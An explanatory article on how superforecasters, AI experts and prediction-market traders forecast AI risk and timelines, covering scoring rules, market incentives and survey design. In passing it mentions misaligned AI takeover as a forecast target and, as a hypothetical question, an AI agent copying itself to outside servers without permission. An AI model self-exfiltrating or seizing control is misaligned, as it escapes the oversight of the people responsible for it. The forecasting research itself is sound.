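# How superforecasters, AI experts and top prediction-market users differ on AI risk and timelines

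## Who the forecasting groups are and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and of how much harm it might cause, come mainly from AI specialists, from "superforecasters" (generalists who have often been right about other subjects), and from successful users of prediction markets and forecasting platforms. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, asked specialists and superforecasters for the odds of global disasters before 2100 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the two groups would combine their knowledge and forecasting skill to reach a shared answer, but they did not. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute reported that the median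 expert put human extinction from any cause at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, and that the two groups disagreed most about AI.

### How people enter each group

Superforecasters got their name from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to forecast political, economic and military events, most of which, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, resolved within twelve months. According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, chose its superforecasters after the first year by taking the top 2% of its forecasters by accuracy, 60 people, and putting them in five teams of twelve. Entry to the wider pool required a bachelor's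 degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests, and 83% of those who met the requirements were men.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the top 2% of forecasters from the contest's first year maintained their accuracy two years in a row. If the first year's ranking had been mostly luck, they would have slipped back towards the average in the second. Their skill when selected explains only part of this record. They also worked in teams with one another and put in more effort, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

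A second route into the pool is through Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* puts its network at nearly 200 superforecasters. The company also runs a free public site, Good Judgment Open, whose best performers can compete for a place. The site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lists the criteria as elite accuracy, good comments and collegiality. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that most superforecasters came in by the first route. Many of the people whose views on AI appear under this name therefore earned it on geopolitical questions more than a decade ago.

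Domain experts are people chosen for their knowledge of a subject without a check of their forecasting record, which leaves much room for judgement about who counts. According to Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT's organisers advertised and approached organisations working on existential risk, academic departments and research labs. They selected 80 experts across several fields. Williams warns against treating the biological-risk experts among them as a representative sample, and the same caution applies to the rest. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about human extinction is common.

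The institute's later survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in 2025. Murphy and colleagues invited highly cited computer scientists and authors of top conference papers, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutions. Of the 339 who answered at least one of the first three surveys, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on policy. People with ties to effective altruism were again more willing to take part (28% of respondents against 14% of those invited), while employees of the top AI labs were less willing (8% against 18%). Reweighting the answers to match the invitation list barely changed the results. Because the 2022 and 2025 surveys chose their "AI experts" differently, differences between their answers may partly reflect who was sampled.

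Metaculus, an online platform where users submit probabilities on future events, has a professional tier called Pro Forecasters. To qualify, a user needs scores in the top 2% of the platform, at least a year of forecasting, and a history of explaining their forecasts in writing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*. These standards are close to those for superforecasters, but the questions used to score Pros include more science and technology. Schoenegger, one of the first Pros, said that nobody yet knew whether good scores over 18 months indicated any accuracy in forecasting the next 40 years.

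On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 when the event occurs and trades at $0.60, the standard reading is that the market puts the chance at 60% (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). Top market users are people who rank near the top of a prediction market by profit or near the top of a forecasting platform by score. Profit and accuracy are different, and a high profit rank does not by itself show that a forecaster is well calibrated. Metaculus is a forecasting platform rather than a prediction market, since its users state probabilities without trading.

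The general public serves as a baseline. In LEAP, this group consists of Americans recruited online, mostly people who had stuck with earlier multi-week studies, and their answers are weighted to match the US population. They are more diligent than ordinary poll respondents, but the median member spent 29 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the experts and 90 for the superforecasters.

One person can belong to several of these groups. Metaculus' *Pro Forecasters* lists Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who also co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and who would count as a domain expert by most definitions. The policy research organisation RAND also runs a forecasting site, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster* invites applications from people who have ranked in the top 50 on Metaculus or Good Judgment Open.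 A survey that puts each person in a single category has to choose which one to use for such people, and agreement between groups that share members is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that don't.

### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

A forecast in this field is a probability attached to a question with a checkable answer. Metaculus' *FAQ* gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a question that is too vague, because people could disagree about whether it had happened. A question about the country's score in a named annual report on freedom can be checked. Once the outcome is known, the question has resolved and the forecasts can be scored.

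The usual measure is the Brier score, first proposed for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast, a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, if an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 30% scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If it does not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.09. The bolder 10% forecast is therefore better by only 0.08 when the event does not happen, but worse by 0.32 when it does. Over many such questions, the two forecasters would tie if 20% of the events happened. The 30% forecaster would do better above that rate, and the 10% forecaster below it.

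Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, rather than a more or less confident one. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest (best) only when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Some publications use a version of this score that is twice as large. Good Judgment Open and the original tournament add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so scores on a yes-or-no question run from 0 to 2 and the 0.81 above becomes 1.62. On that scale, superforecasters in the tournament's second year averaged 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last. Ordinary teams with training in probability averaged 0.40 and 0.16, and untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 and 0.26.

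Scores from different sets of questions can't be compared directly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that ten professionals hired by Metaculus scored 0.0225 as a group on one set, equivalent to putting 85% on the right answer every time. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions for testing AI systems against people. That is equivalent to putting about 67% on the right answer every time. The professionals may have had easier questions. To account for differences in difficulty, Good Judgment Open ranks its users by how far they beat the crowd on the questions they answered, and Mellers and colleagues standardised scores within each question before comparing groups.

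Calibration is a narrower idea. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Mellers and colleagues measured this by grouping forecasts by stated probability and comparing each group with how often its events occurred. Their volunteers were well calibrated overall but somewhat overconfident, especially at the extreme. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time.

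A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. If one event in ten happens, a forecaster who answers 10% to every question is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score measures both calibration and resolution, which is the ability to give high probabilities to events that will happen and low ones to events that will not. It equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how variable the events themselves are. The forecaster who always says 10% has zero calibration error and zero resolution, so their score of 0.09 comes entirely from the variability of the events. Superforecasters had better calibration and resolution than the other groups, and Mellers and colleagues attribute their advantage largely to resolution.

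These tools work best when probabilities are moderate and there are many outcomes to score. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 6% scores 0.0036, a difference that noise on a few other questions would outweigh.

### Why surveys report the median

Surveys usually summarise a group by its median, the forecast with half the group above it and half below. The median tends to be more accurate than the typical member's forecast because individual errors partly cancel out. If five people give an event probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 80%, the median is 10% and the mean is 23.4%.

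| | Event does not happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five individual scores | 0.139 | 0.671 |
| Score of the mean forecast (23.4%) | 0.055 | 0.587 |
| Score of the median forecast (10%) | 0.010 | 0.810 |

The mean forecast beats the average individual score in both columns, and with squared errors it can never do worse. The median can. It almost ignores the person at 80%, which makes the forecast better if that person is confused and much worse if that person knows something. In practice, outliers seem to be mistaken more often than well informed. *AIA Forecaster* compares the two methods on ForecastBench and finds that the median scores slightly better than the mean for superforecasters (0.1110 against 0.1123) and much better for the public (0.1450 against 0.1586). One would expect the public to gain more if its extreme answers were mostly mistakes.

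Averaging forecasts cancels out errors only if the errors differ, and Metaculus adds that the whole group must not lean the same way. Mellers and colleagues found in their 2023 review that the benefit of averaging came almost entirely from reducing noise. If most AI experts or most superforecasters share a bias, asking more of them will make the median steadier but won't remove the bias. A median also hides how much the forecasters disagree. In LEAP, differences between experts made up 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%.

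### AGI, timelines and the difference between an estimate and an attitude

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, so survey designers write their own. One Forecasting Research Institute project asked about "powerful AI", defined as systems that outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained this definition in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a level like one of these. Two timelines are comparable only if they refer to the same level, because a difference in definition alone can produce a gap of several years.

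The institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Someone who expects AI to bring mass unemployment or a permanent dictatorship, but few deaths, should therefore give a low probability that AI will cause either.

The superforecasters' lower estimate in the XPT is poor evidence that they were unconcerned, because people can give a low probability and still worry a great deal. Outcomes can in principle show that one probability estimate was better than another, but they can't score how alarming or urgent a person finds the prospect. Metaculus similarly distinguishes its own questions from an opinion poll that asks "How worried are you about the environment?" Two people can agree on a 1% chance of extinction this century and disagree about whether that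 is a reason to stop building AI. Karger called the headline figures for extinction from any cause very big, including the superforecasters' 1%.

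## Top prediction-market users and what their rank measures

The top users on the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold are usually those who have made the most profit. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses a play currency called mana. Metaculus instead ranks people by accuracy. Forecasting skill helps in both kinds of ranking, but other things also raise profit, some of which have little to do with forecasting.

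### Profit and accuracy

Suppose a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, and the true chance of the event is 70%. One trader thinks the chance is 65% and another thinks it is 95%, so both have reason to buy. Each contract brings them the same profit or loss, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, differ.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per contract, either trader | +40 cents | −60 cents | +10 cents |
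| Brier score of the 65% forecast | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Brier score of the 95% forecast | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Both traders profit from correctly judging that 60 cents is too low, but only the accuracy score penalises the 95% forecast for being much too high. Someone who thinks 60% is about right has no reason to trade, so they can't move up a profit ranking however good their judgement is.

Overconfidence can even help a trader reach the top. The Kelly criterion is a standard rule for choosing the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. Following it, the careful trader, at 65%, would stake 12.5% of their funds on this contract, and the bolder trader, at 95%, would stake 87.5%. Over five separate bets like this one, the bolder trader has a 17% chance of winning every time and ending with ten times the starting money. The careful trader would be up only about 50% after five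 wins. With four wins and one loss, the bolder trader would be down 21% and the careful one up 21%. If a hundred people bet like the bolder trader, each on different events, most would lose money, but about 17 would finish far above every careful trader.

### What else lifts a rank

Profit can depend more on how much a trader stakes than on how well they forecast. A trader who puts $100 on the contract above expects to make about $17. Another who puts $10,000 on a 60-cent contract with a true chance of 61% expects to make about $167, with a tenth of the edge. Dividing profit by the amount traded doesn't fully solve this. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that active traders buy and sell the same contracts repeatedly, which inflates their volume and pulls their rate of return towards zero.

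Some traders profit without any view on whether the event will happen. Someone who offers to buy at 59 cents and sell at 61 makes 2 cents whenever other people accept both offers. If "yes" costs 48 cents on one exchange and "no" costs 49 on another, buying both costs 97 cents and returns $1 whatever happens, as long as the two contracts have the same terms. The fastest traders get these opportunities, and they are usually the ones with the best software. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that successful traders tended to post offers at a chosen price and wait, while unsuccessful ones accepted existing offers. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the gains.

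Traders can also profit from private information. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* describes an investigation by Norwegian officials into a surge of bets placed on María Corina Machado hours before she won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. An AI company employee who knows a release date would have the same kind of advantage when betting on that release, even without any special insight into where AI is heading. Akey and colleagues doubt that insider trading explains the largest winners' results.

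The leading account may be run by an AI rather than a human forecaster. In the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a startup founder says that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If a survey asked this founder about AI risk, the account's profits would be evidence of the program's skill, not his.

On every platform, rank depends partly on how many hours users spend and which questions they choose. Someone who follows hundreds of markets will find more mistaken prices than an equally good forecaster with an hour a week, and can also avoid the hard questions. Accuracy rankings can be affected too. Eli Lifland, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, once ranked tenth on a Metaculus leaderboard. A fellow forecaster put Lifland's accuracy at about the level of the site's combined forecast, which is very good for an individual, but the rank also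 reflected how many questions Lifland had answered, which the leaderboard rewarded heavily.

Most of the money in prediction markets is in subjects far from AI. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2026) examined 1.54 million Polymarket wallets (trading accounts) active in 2026. About 69% had lost money, and the top 1% held 89% of all profits. Those top wallets did much of their buying in sports and cryptocurrency markets. A trader could therefore rank high on Polymarket overall without ever having traded a contract about AI.

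### How much luck can explain

If 1,000 people with no skill each make 20 bets at even odds, an average of about 21 will win 15 or more, because each person has a 2.07% chance of doing so. At $100 a bet, anyone who wins 15 or more is at least $1,000 ahead. There is a 72% chance that at least one person in the group wins 17 or more.

Suppose instead that 50 of the 1,000 traders are skilled enough to win 60% of their bets, and the other 950 win half. About 6 of the skilled traders and 20 of the unskilled will win 15 or more of their 20 bets, so roughly three-quarters of the leaders will still be unskilled traders who got lucky. A second round of 20 bets would help to separate the two groups, because a skilled trader has a 12.6% chance of winning 15 or more again and an unskilled one has a 2.1% chance.

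Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues tested 1.72 million Polymarket accounts for skill, according to The Jerusalem Post. The test compares an account's actual profit with what it would have made if the direction of its trades had been random. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that 3.14% of accounts were skilled winners, meaning that random trading would have done as well less than 5% of the time. Another 29% made a profit but failed the test, and these "lucky winners" took 69% of the gains. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed real skill, and that about 60% of the lucky winners later began to lose.

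The 3.14% figure is weak evidence of skill on its own, since up to about 5% of accounts with no skill would pass a test with a 5% threshold. The better evidence is that 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on a different set, which would rarely happen by chance. But the skilled group includes sports bettors, weather modellers and arbitrageurs, as well as people who may have had inside information. Akey and colleagues are more doubtful that performance persists. They found that good months were only modestly likely to follow good months, and that even this might be due to which accounts remained in the sample.

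The coin-flip example also assumes that bets are independent, which they often are not. A trader who buys 20 contracts that all depend on one election has in effect made one bet. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* found that 50.6% of traders in strongly Republican US zip codes finished in profit, against 33.7% in strongly Democratic ones. The pattern matched where buyers of Trump contracts lived in 2024, and the study found no sign that people in Republican areas were better forecasters. Similarly, AI contracts on benchmark scores, model releases and company revenues can all pay off together if progress is fast, so a trader who has only bet on fast progress can appear to have many separate successes. In simulations, when Jia and Sun's statistical test ignored links between events, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the traders it identified as skilled had no skill.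 Accounting for the links cut that share to below 1%.

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) studied sets of Polymarket contracts that ask about the same event with successive deadlines. It separated profits from predicting when an event would happen from profits from predicting whether it would happen at all. Among 13,241 accounts with timing profits in at least five such sets, an estimated 1.4% to 3.8% had real skill at timing, and the share was higher among more active accounts. The study found almost no accounts with real skill at predicting whether an event would happen, which is the kind of question AI catastrophe poses. If the pattern held for AI, a strong trading record would be better evidence for someone's timelines than for their estimate of the risk, though the trades in the study covered far shorter periods than either.

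### How accurate the platforms are as a whole

A market can be accurate even if most of its users are not, because the price combines many trades. The largest test so far is *The knowability of the future*, a preprint by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, who published the study in PNAS in October 2026. They compared about a million forecasts on resolved questions with the outcomes. The questions came from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covered twelve subject areas, and ran from hours to years. Events with a forecast probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, on all four platforms and in many of the subject areas.

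Technology was one of the exceptions. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a news report on the study, the platforms overestimated the chances of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated those of election events. This is a weak reason to think that the true chance of an AI event priced at 30% may be somewhat lower, because the report doesn't give the size of the error and "technology" covers much more than AI. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) found in 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket that calibration also varies with how far off the event is and how large the trades are. Good average calibration across all subjects therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on AI.

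In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) wrote of the overall result, "Can't beat that." Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objected that calibration is too low a bar, since well-calibrated forecasts can still carry little information. But on Decker's own stricter test, which used Brier scores, the markets consistently beat every rival forecast in the comparison except sports-betting odds, which are also market prices. According to NEWSru.co.il, the PNAS study also found that the platforms were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Later gains came mostly from distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

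All of this evidence comes from questions that have resolved, with people still around to collect.

### Why a market cannot price extinction

If a contract pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2100, a trader who believes the chance is 10% would normally consider 10 cents a fair price. But the trader would not be alive to spend the dollar, so buying at that price just loses 10 cents. Selling means putting up 90 cents and getting $1 back if humanity survives. If it doesn't, the 90 cents would have been worthless anyway. Apart from the cost of waiting, the trader gains by selling at any price above zero, and so would someone who believed the chance was 50%.

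But a seller who waits until 2100 to be paid gives up a lot of interest. At 4% interest, a dollar paid at the end of 2100 is worth between 5 and 6 cents at the end of 2026. The 90 cents that the seller puts up would grow to about $16 in a savings account by then. Even someone certain that humanity will survive would earn more by leaving the money in the bank. If the exchange paid the same 4% on money tied up in trades, selling at 10 cents would earn only about 0.14% a year more than that interest. A badly wrong price can therefore stay wrong for decades, because hardly anyone gains much by correcting it.

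Using play money or points doesn't solve the problem of rewarding correct forecasts of extinction. On Manifold, traders in "AI doom" markets can't benefit from a "yes" outcome, and one user has described the markets as polls weighted by mana, the site's play money. On Metaculus, the same problem affects the expected Brier score, *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², where *p* is the forecaster's belief and *q* is the reported probability. Nobody receives a score after extinction, so the first term drops out and leaves (1 − *p*)*q*². The best report is then *q* = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. Metaculus users have joked about exploiting this.

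Two people can bet on extinction, even though nobody could collect afterward, if the optimist pays first. The optimist gives the pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in ten years if both are still alive. At 4% interest, the break-even repayment is $148 for someone who sees no risk of extinction and $164 for someone who puts the risk at 10% over the decade. That difference amounts to about one percentage point of interest a year, which the optimist's worry that the pessimist won't repay could easily outweigh.

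These difficulties shrink when the event is close and most traders will survive it. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic that year at 19%, and the price later fell to 5%, according to Scientific American. Someone who thought 19% was too high could sell and collect within months. Traders can also collect quickly on contracts about whether an AI company will release a model by March, or whether an AI system will reach some benchmark score by the summer. If such a contract costs 60 cents, has a 70% chance of paying out and resolves in three months, a buyer can expect a return of about 17%, compared with 1% from the bank. A long run of profits on separate questions of this kind would be good evidence of AI-specific forecasting skill, once speed and inside information had been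 ruled out as explanations.

A market price reflects everyone who traded, not just the best traders, so researchers have to ask leading market users what they think about AI risk. Large traders may have little lasting influence on the price. Decker tracked people who won bets largely by luck and then put much of their winnings into other markets, and the extra money did not move prices in the short run.

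On ordinary questions, asking people for probabilities can also produce more accurate forecasts than having them trade. Another article in Scientific American describes a two-year tournament in which researchers randomly assigned participants either to trade in a market or to state their probabilities directly. Across almost 300 geopolitical questions, the combined stated probabilities had errors 10–20% smaller than those of the market prices. Because the assignment was random, the difference came from the method rather than from who took part.

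### What leading forecasters have said about AI risk

No one appears to have published a survey of top Manifold, Polymarket, Kalshi or Metaculus users on AI risk. The nearest evidence comes from Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, and from the combined forecasts on Metaculus. The two forecast different events.

| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, 13 members, 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes before advanced AI | 25% |
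| Metaculus community | Human extinction from any cause before 2100 | 0.3% |
| Metaculus community | A fall of more than 95% in world population by 2100, from any cause | 12.16% |
| Metaculus Prediction | The same fall of more than 95% | 3.66% |

In Samotsvety's question, a takeover means that AI systems pursuing unintended goals end up in control instead of humans. A takeover need not kill anyone, so the 25% is not an estimate of extinction. The estimate also leaves out futures in which another disaster comes before AI systems that can plan and act strategically. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, but their question was about deaths. The difference in wording must explain some of the twelvefold gap, though probably not all of it.

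Samotsvety is an imperfect substitute for top market users. Its members are known for accuracy rather than trading profits. The thirteen who chose to work on an AI forecast may have been more worried about AI than other forecasters with similar records, and they had probably thought about the question for longer than most. Lifland gave little weight to Metaculus's views on AI, guessing that fewer than 20% of the site's AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading one long report on the risk. Lifland also thought the site rewarded shallow forecasts on many questions.

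When Samotsvety published its forecast, readers compared it with a figure of 2–2.5% for AI from Metaculus. In the site's Ragnarök series, forecasters estimate the chance that at least 10% of humanity will die within five years. They then estimate how likely each cause would be if that happened, and how likely the death toll would be to pass 95%. Multiplying these estimates gives a probability for each kind of disaster. As with the XPT, an AI takeover without mass deaths would not count.

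The Metaculus figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. Extinction should be less likely than a 95% fall in population, because it is a narrower event, but 0.3% for extinction and 12.16% for the fall imply that only about one such collapse in 40 would end in extinction. On another Metaculus question, about how the existential risk from AGI depends on when AGI arrives, the answers ranged from 9.3% to 50%. Different people answered each question, few of them had much to gain from a careful answer, and all these figures may have changed since.

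The method of combining forecasts also makes a large difference. The Metaculus community estimate of the chance of near-extinction, which summarises the forecasts of the site's users in general, is 12.16%. The Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to the users with the best records, is 3.66%. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2024) describes this weighting method. When forecasters compared the two methods in 2022 on resolved yes-or-no questions, the scores were almost the same, at 0.438 for the weighted version and 0.426 for the community, where higher is better. Past accuracy therefore gave little reason to prefer one method over the other.

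## How to survey forecasters about events decades away

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.4% and another puts it at 3%, close to the medians of the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts. If humanity survives, someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should then trust the first only slightly more, with a weight of 50.7% against 49.3%. A hundred independent risks of this size would be far more informative. The chance that none of them happened would be 67% if each had a probability of 0.4%, but only 5% if each had a probability of 3%. Human extinction from AI is a single event, though, and if it happens, nobody will be left to reward the forecaster who gave it the higher probability.

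In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock described slow feedback and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes as obstacles to forecasting distant events. Researchers have tried to address these problems by asking about nearer events, asking conditional questions, paying people to predict one another's forecasts, and surveying the same people repeatedly.

### Near-term questions

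The simplest approach is to ask the same people about something that will resolve soon and bears on the distant event. Suppose the forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 3% gives a 60% chance that an AI agent will copy itself to outside servers without permission by 2028, and the forecaster who puts the risk at 0.4% gives a 20% chance. If an agent does so, the first forecaster will have given the outcome three times the probability that the second did. Someone who had trusted them equally should then weight them 75 to 25, which raises the weighted average of their extinction forecasts from 1.7% to about 2.4%.

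This calculation works only if forecasters who are right about the near event are more likely to be right about extinction. A person can judge correctly how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. Questions that resolve quickly also tend to be about easily measured things, such as spending and test scores, which may have little to do with the danger.

The XPT included 45 shorter-run questions partly for this purpose. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The comparison therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that would not have shown whether accuracy over three years carries over to 78 years.

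### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens, can show where two people disagree. Suppose one forecaster puts the overall risk of extinction at 3% and another puts it at 0.4%. The first thinks there is a 75% chance of AGI by 2070, and the second thinks there is a 10% chance. Both see a 4% risk of extinction if AGI arrives by then and almost no risk otherwise. Their overall forecasts differ only because they disagree about when AGI will arrive: 75% of 4% is 3%, and 10% of 4% is 0.4%.

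After the XPT, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction in the tournament among those who answered both questions. But the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause and gave no detailed definition, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the AGI assumption. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2070, nobody will be able to score the conditional forecasts.

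Conditional forecasts are also a poor guide to what a policy would achieve. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains this with the example of face masks. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still expect more COVID-19 deaths if the government mandates masks, because governments are more likely to do so when many people are dying.

The same could happen with a law on AI safety. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be visibly dangerous. If it does, the government has an 80% chance of passing a strict law, compared with 10% otherwise. The law halves the risk of catastrophe, from 10% to 5% if AI is visibly dangerous and from 1% to 0.5% if it isn't. A forecaster who believed all this should put the risk at 3.5% if the law passes and 1.5% if it doesn't. The law would appear to more than double the risk, even though it halves the risk in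 both cases.

Karger and colleagues suggested asking people to imagine that the policy takes effect immediately and that nothing else changes at first. This is a better question about cause and effect, but nobody can observe the world both with and without the policy, so the answers can't be checked against what happens.

### Paying people to predict other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward forecasts about events decades away. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two independent groups, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organisers can pay out as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the event is 75 years away.

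The prize rewards agreement, which doesn't by itself give forecasters a reason to be accurate. In Karger and colleagues' model, however, each forecaster must work to get information, and everyone's information is unbiased. A person's best guess at the truth is therefore also their best guess at what other careful people will conclude. Working harder improves both guesses, so a larger prize should produce more accurate forecasts.

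Forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and who win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always do the serious modelling, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, they have to do it too in order to match hers.

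With AI risk, people have good reason to doubt that careful work leads everyone to the same answer. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 3% would expect the largest prize from reporting 3%. If they want to minimize the squared distances from both numbers, with weight *a* on being right and weight *b* on the prize, their best report is (10*a* + 3*b*)/(*a* + *b*), which is 6.5% when the weights are equal. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a biased answer from people with strong forecasting records. This is less reassuring for questions about AI when those records come from geopolitics.

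Someone with private information has a similar reason to withhold it, because the other team may not know it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so Karger and colleagues recommend keeping team membership secret, monitoring how forecasters think about the questions, and using more than two teams. They also suggest having outside judges score forecasters' written reasons to discourage laziness.

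An experiment in June 2021 tested two incentives on 1,284 people recruited online. They forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another could win $100 for matching the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and a control group entered a lottery for $100. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions, with a prize for accuracy. The error scores are in units of the control group's spread, and lower scores are better.

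| Group | People | Median error score | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 |

Rewarding people for agreeing with superforecasters worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy, and both worked better than a lottery. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecast, rewarding accuracy did slightly better than rewarding agreement (−0.61 against −0.51).

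But the experiment tested something easier than reciprocal scoring. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classes it as closer to "proxy scoring", in which people are scored against a trusted estimate. The superforecasters were trying to predict real outcomes that would be known within four weeks, so the people trying to match them had a reason to predict those outcomes too. On extinction by 2100, each group can only predict the other, and if both are wrong, they won't find out from the outcome.

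Karger and colleagues came closer to the real problem when they asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters to estimate how eleven policies and two combinations of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams converged on recommendations that the researchers thought held up well in hindsight. Their agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since the prizes rewarded agreement.

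In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts for dates after 2030 and separately predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. Separating the two removed the pressure to disguise an unusual belief, but it also meant that the reciprocal score, which measured how well participants predicted others, didn't directly reward their own forecasts. People who predicted others well tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. However, the superforecasters' advantage in these scores came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters belong to a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may reflect knowledge of their colleagues' opinions rather than better judgment about extinction risk.

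### Repeated panels

If the median expert expects AGI in 2045 in one survey and in 2038 in the next, the reason could be new evidence or just different respondents. A panel survey asks the same people each time, so researchers can see who has changed their mind and, as questions resolve, who has been accurate.

Surveying the same forecasters repeatedly can reveal some mistakes before the outcome is known. Someone who says 1% today but expects to say 3% next year should already be saying 3%. Over many questions, a good forecaster's revisions should therefore average out to about zero. If a group revises its forecasts towards faster AI progress year after year, it has probably been too slow to respond to the evidence. But a run of surprising news could produce the same pattern, because forecasts about AI tend to move together.

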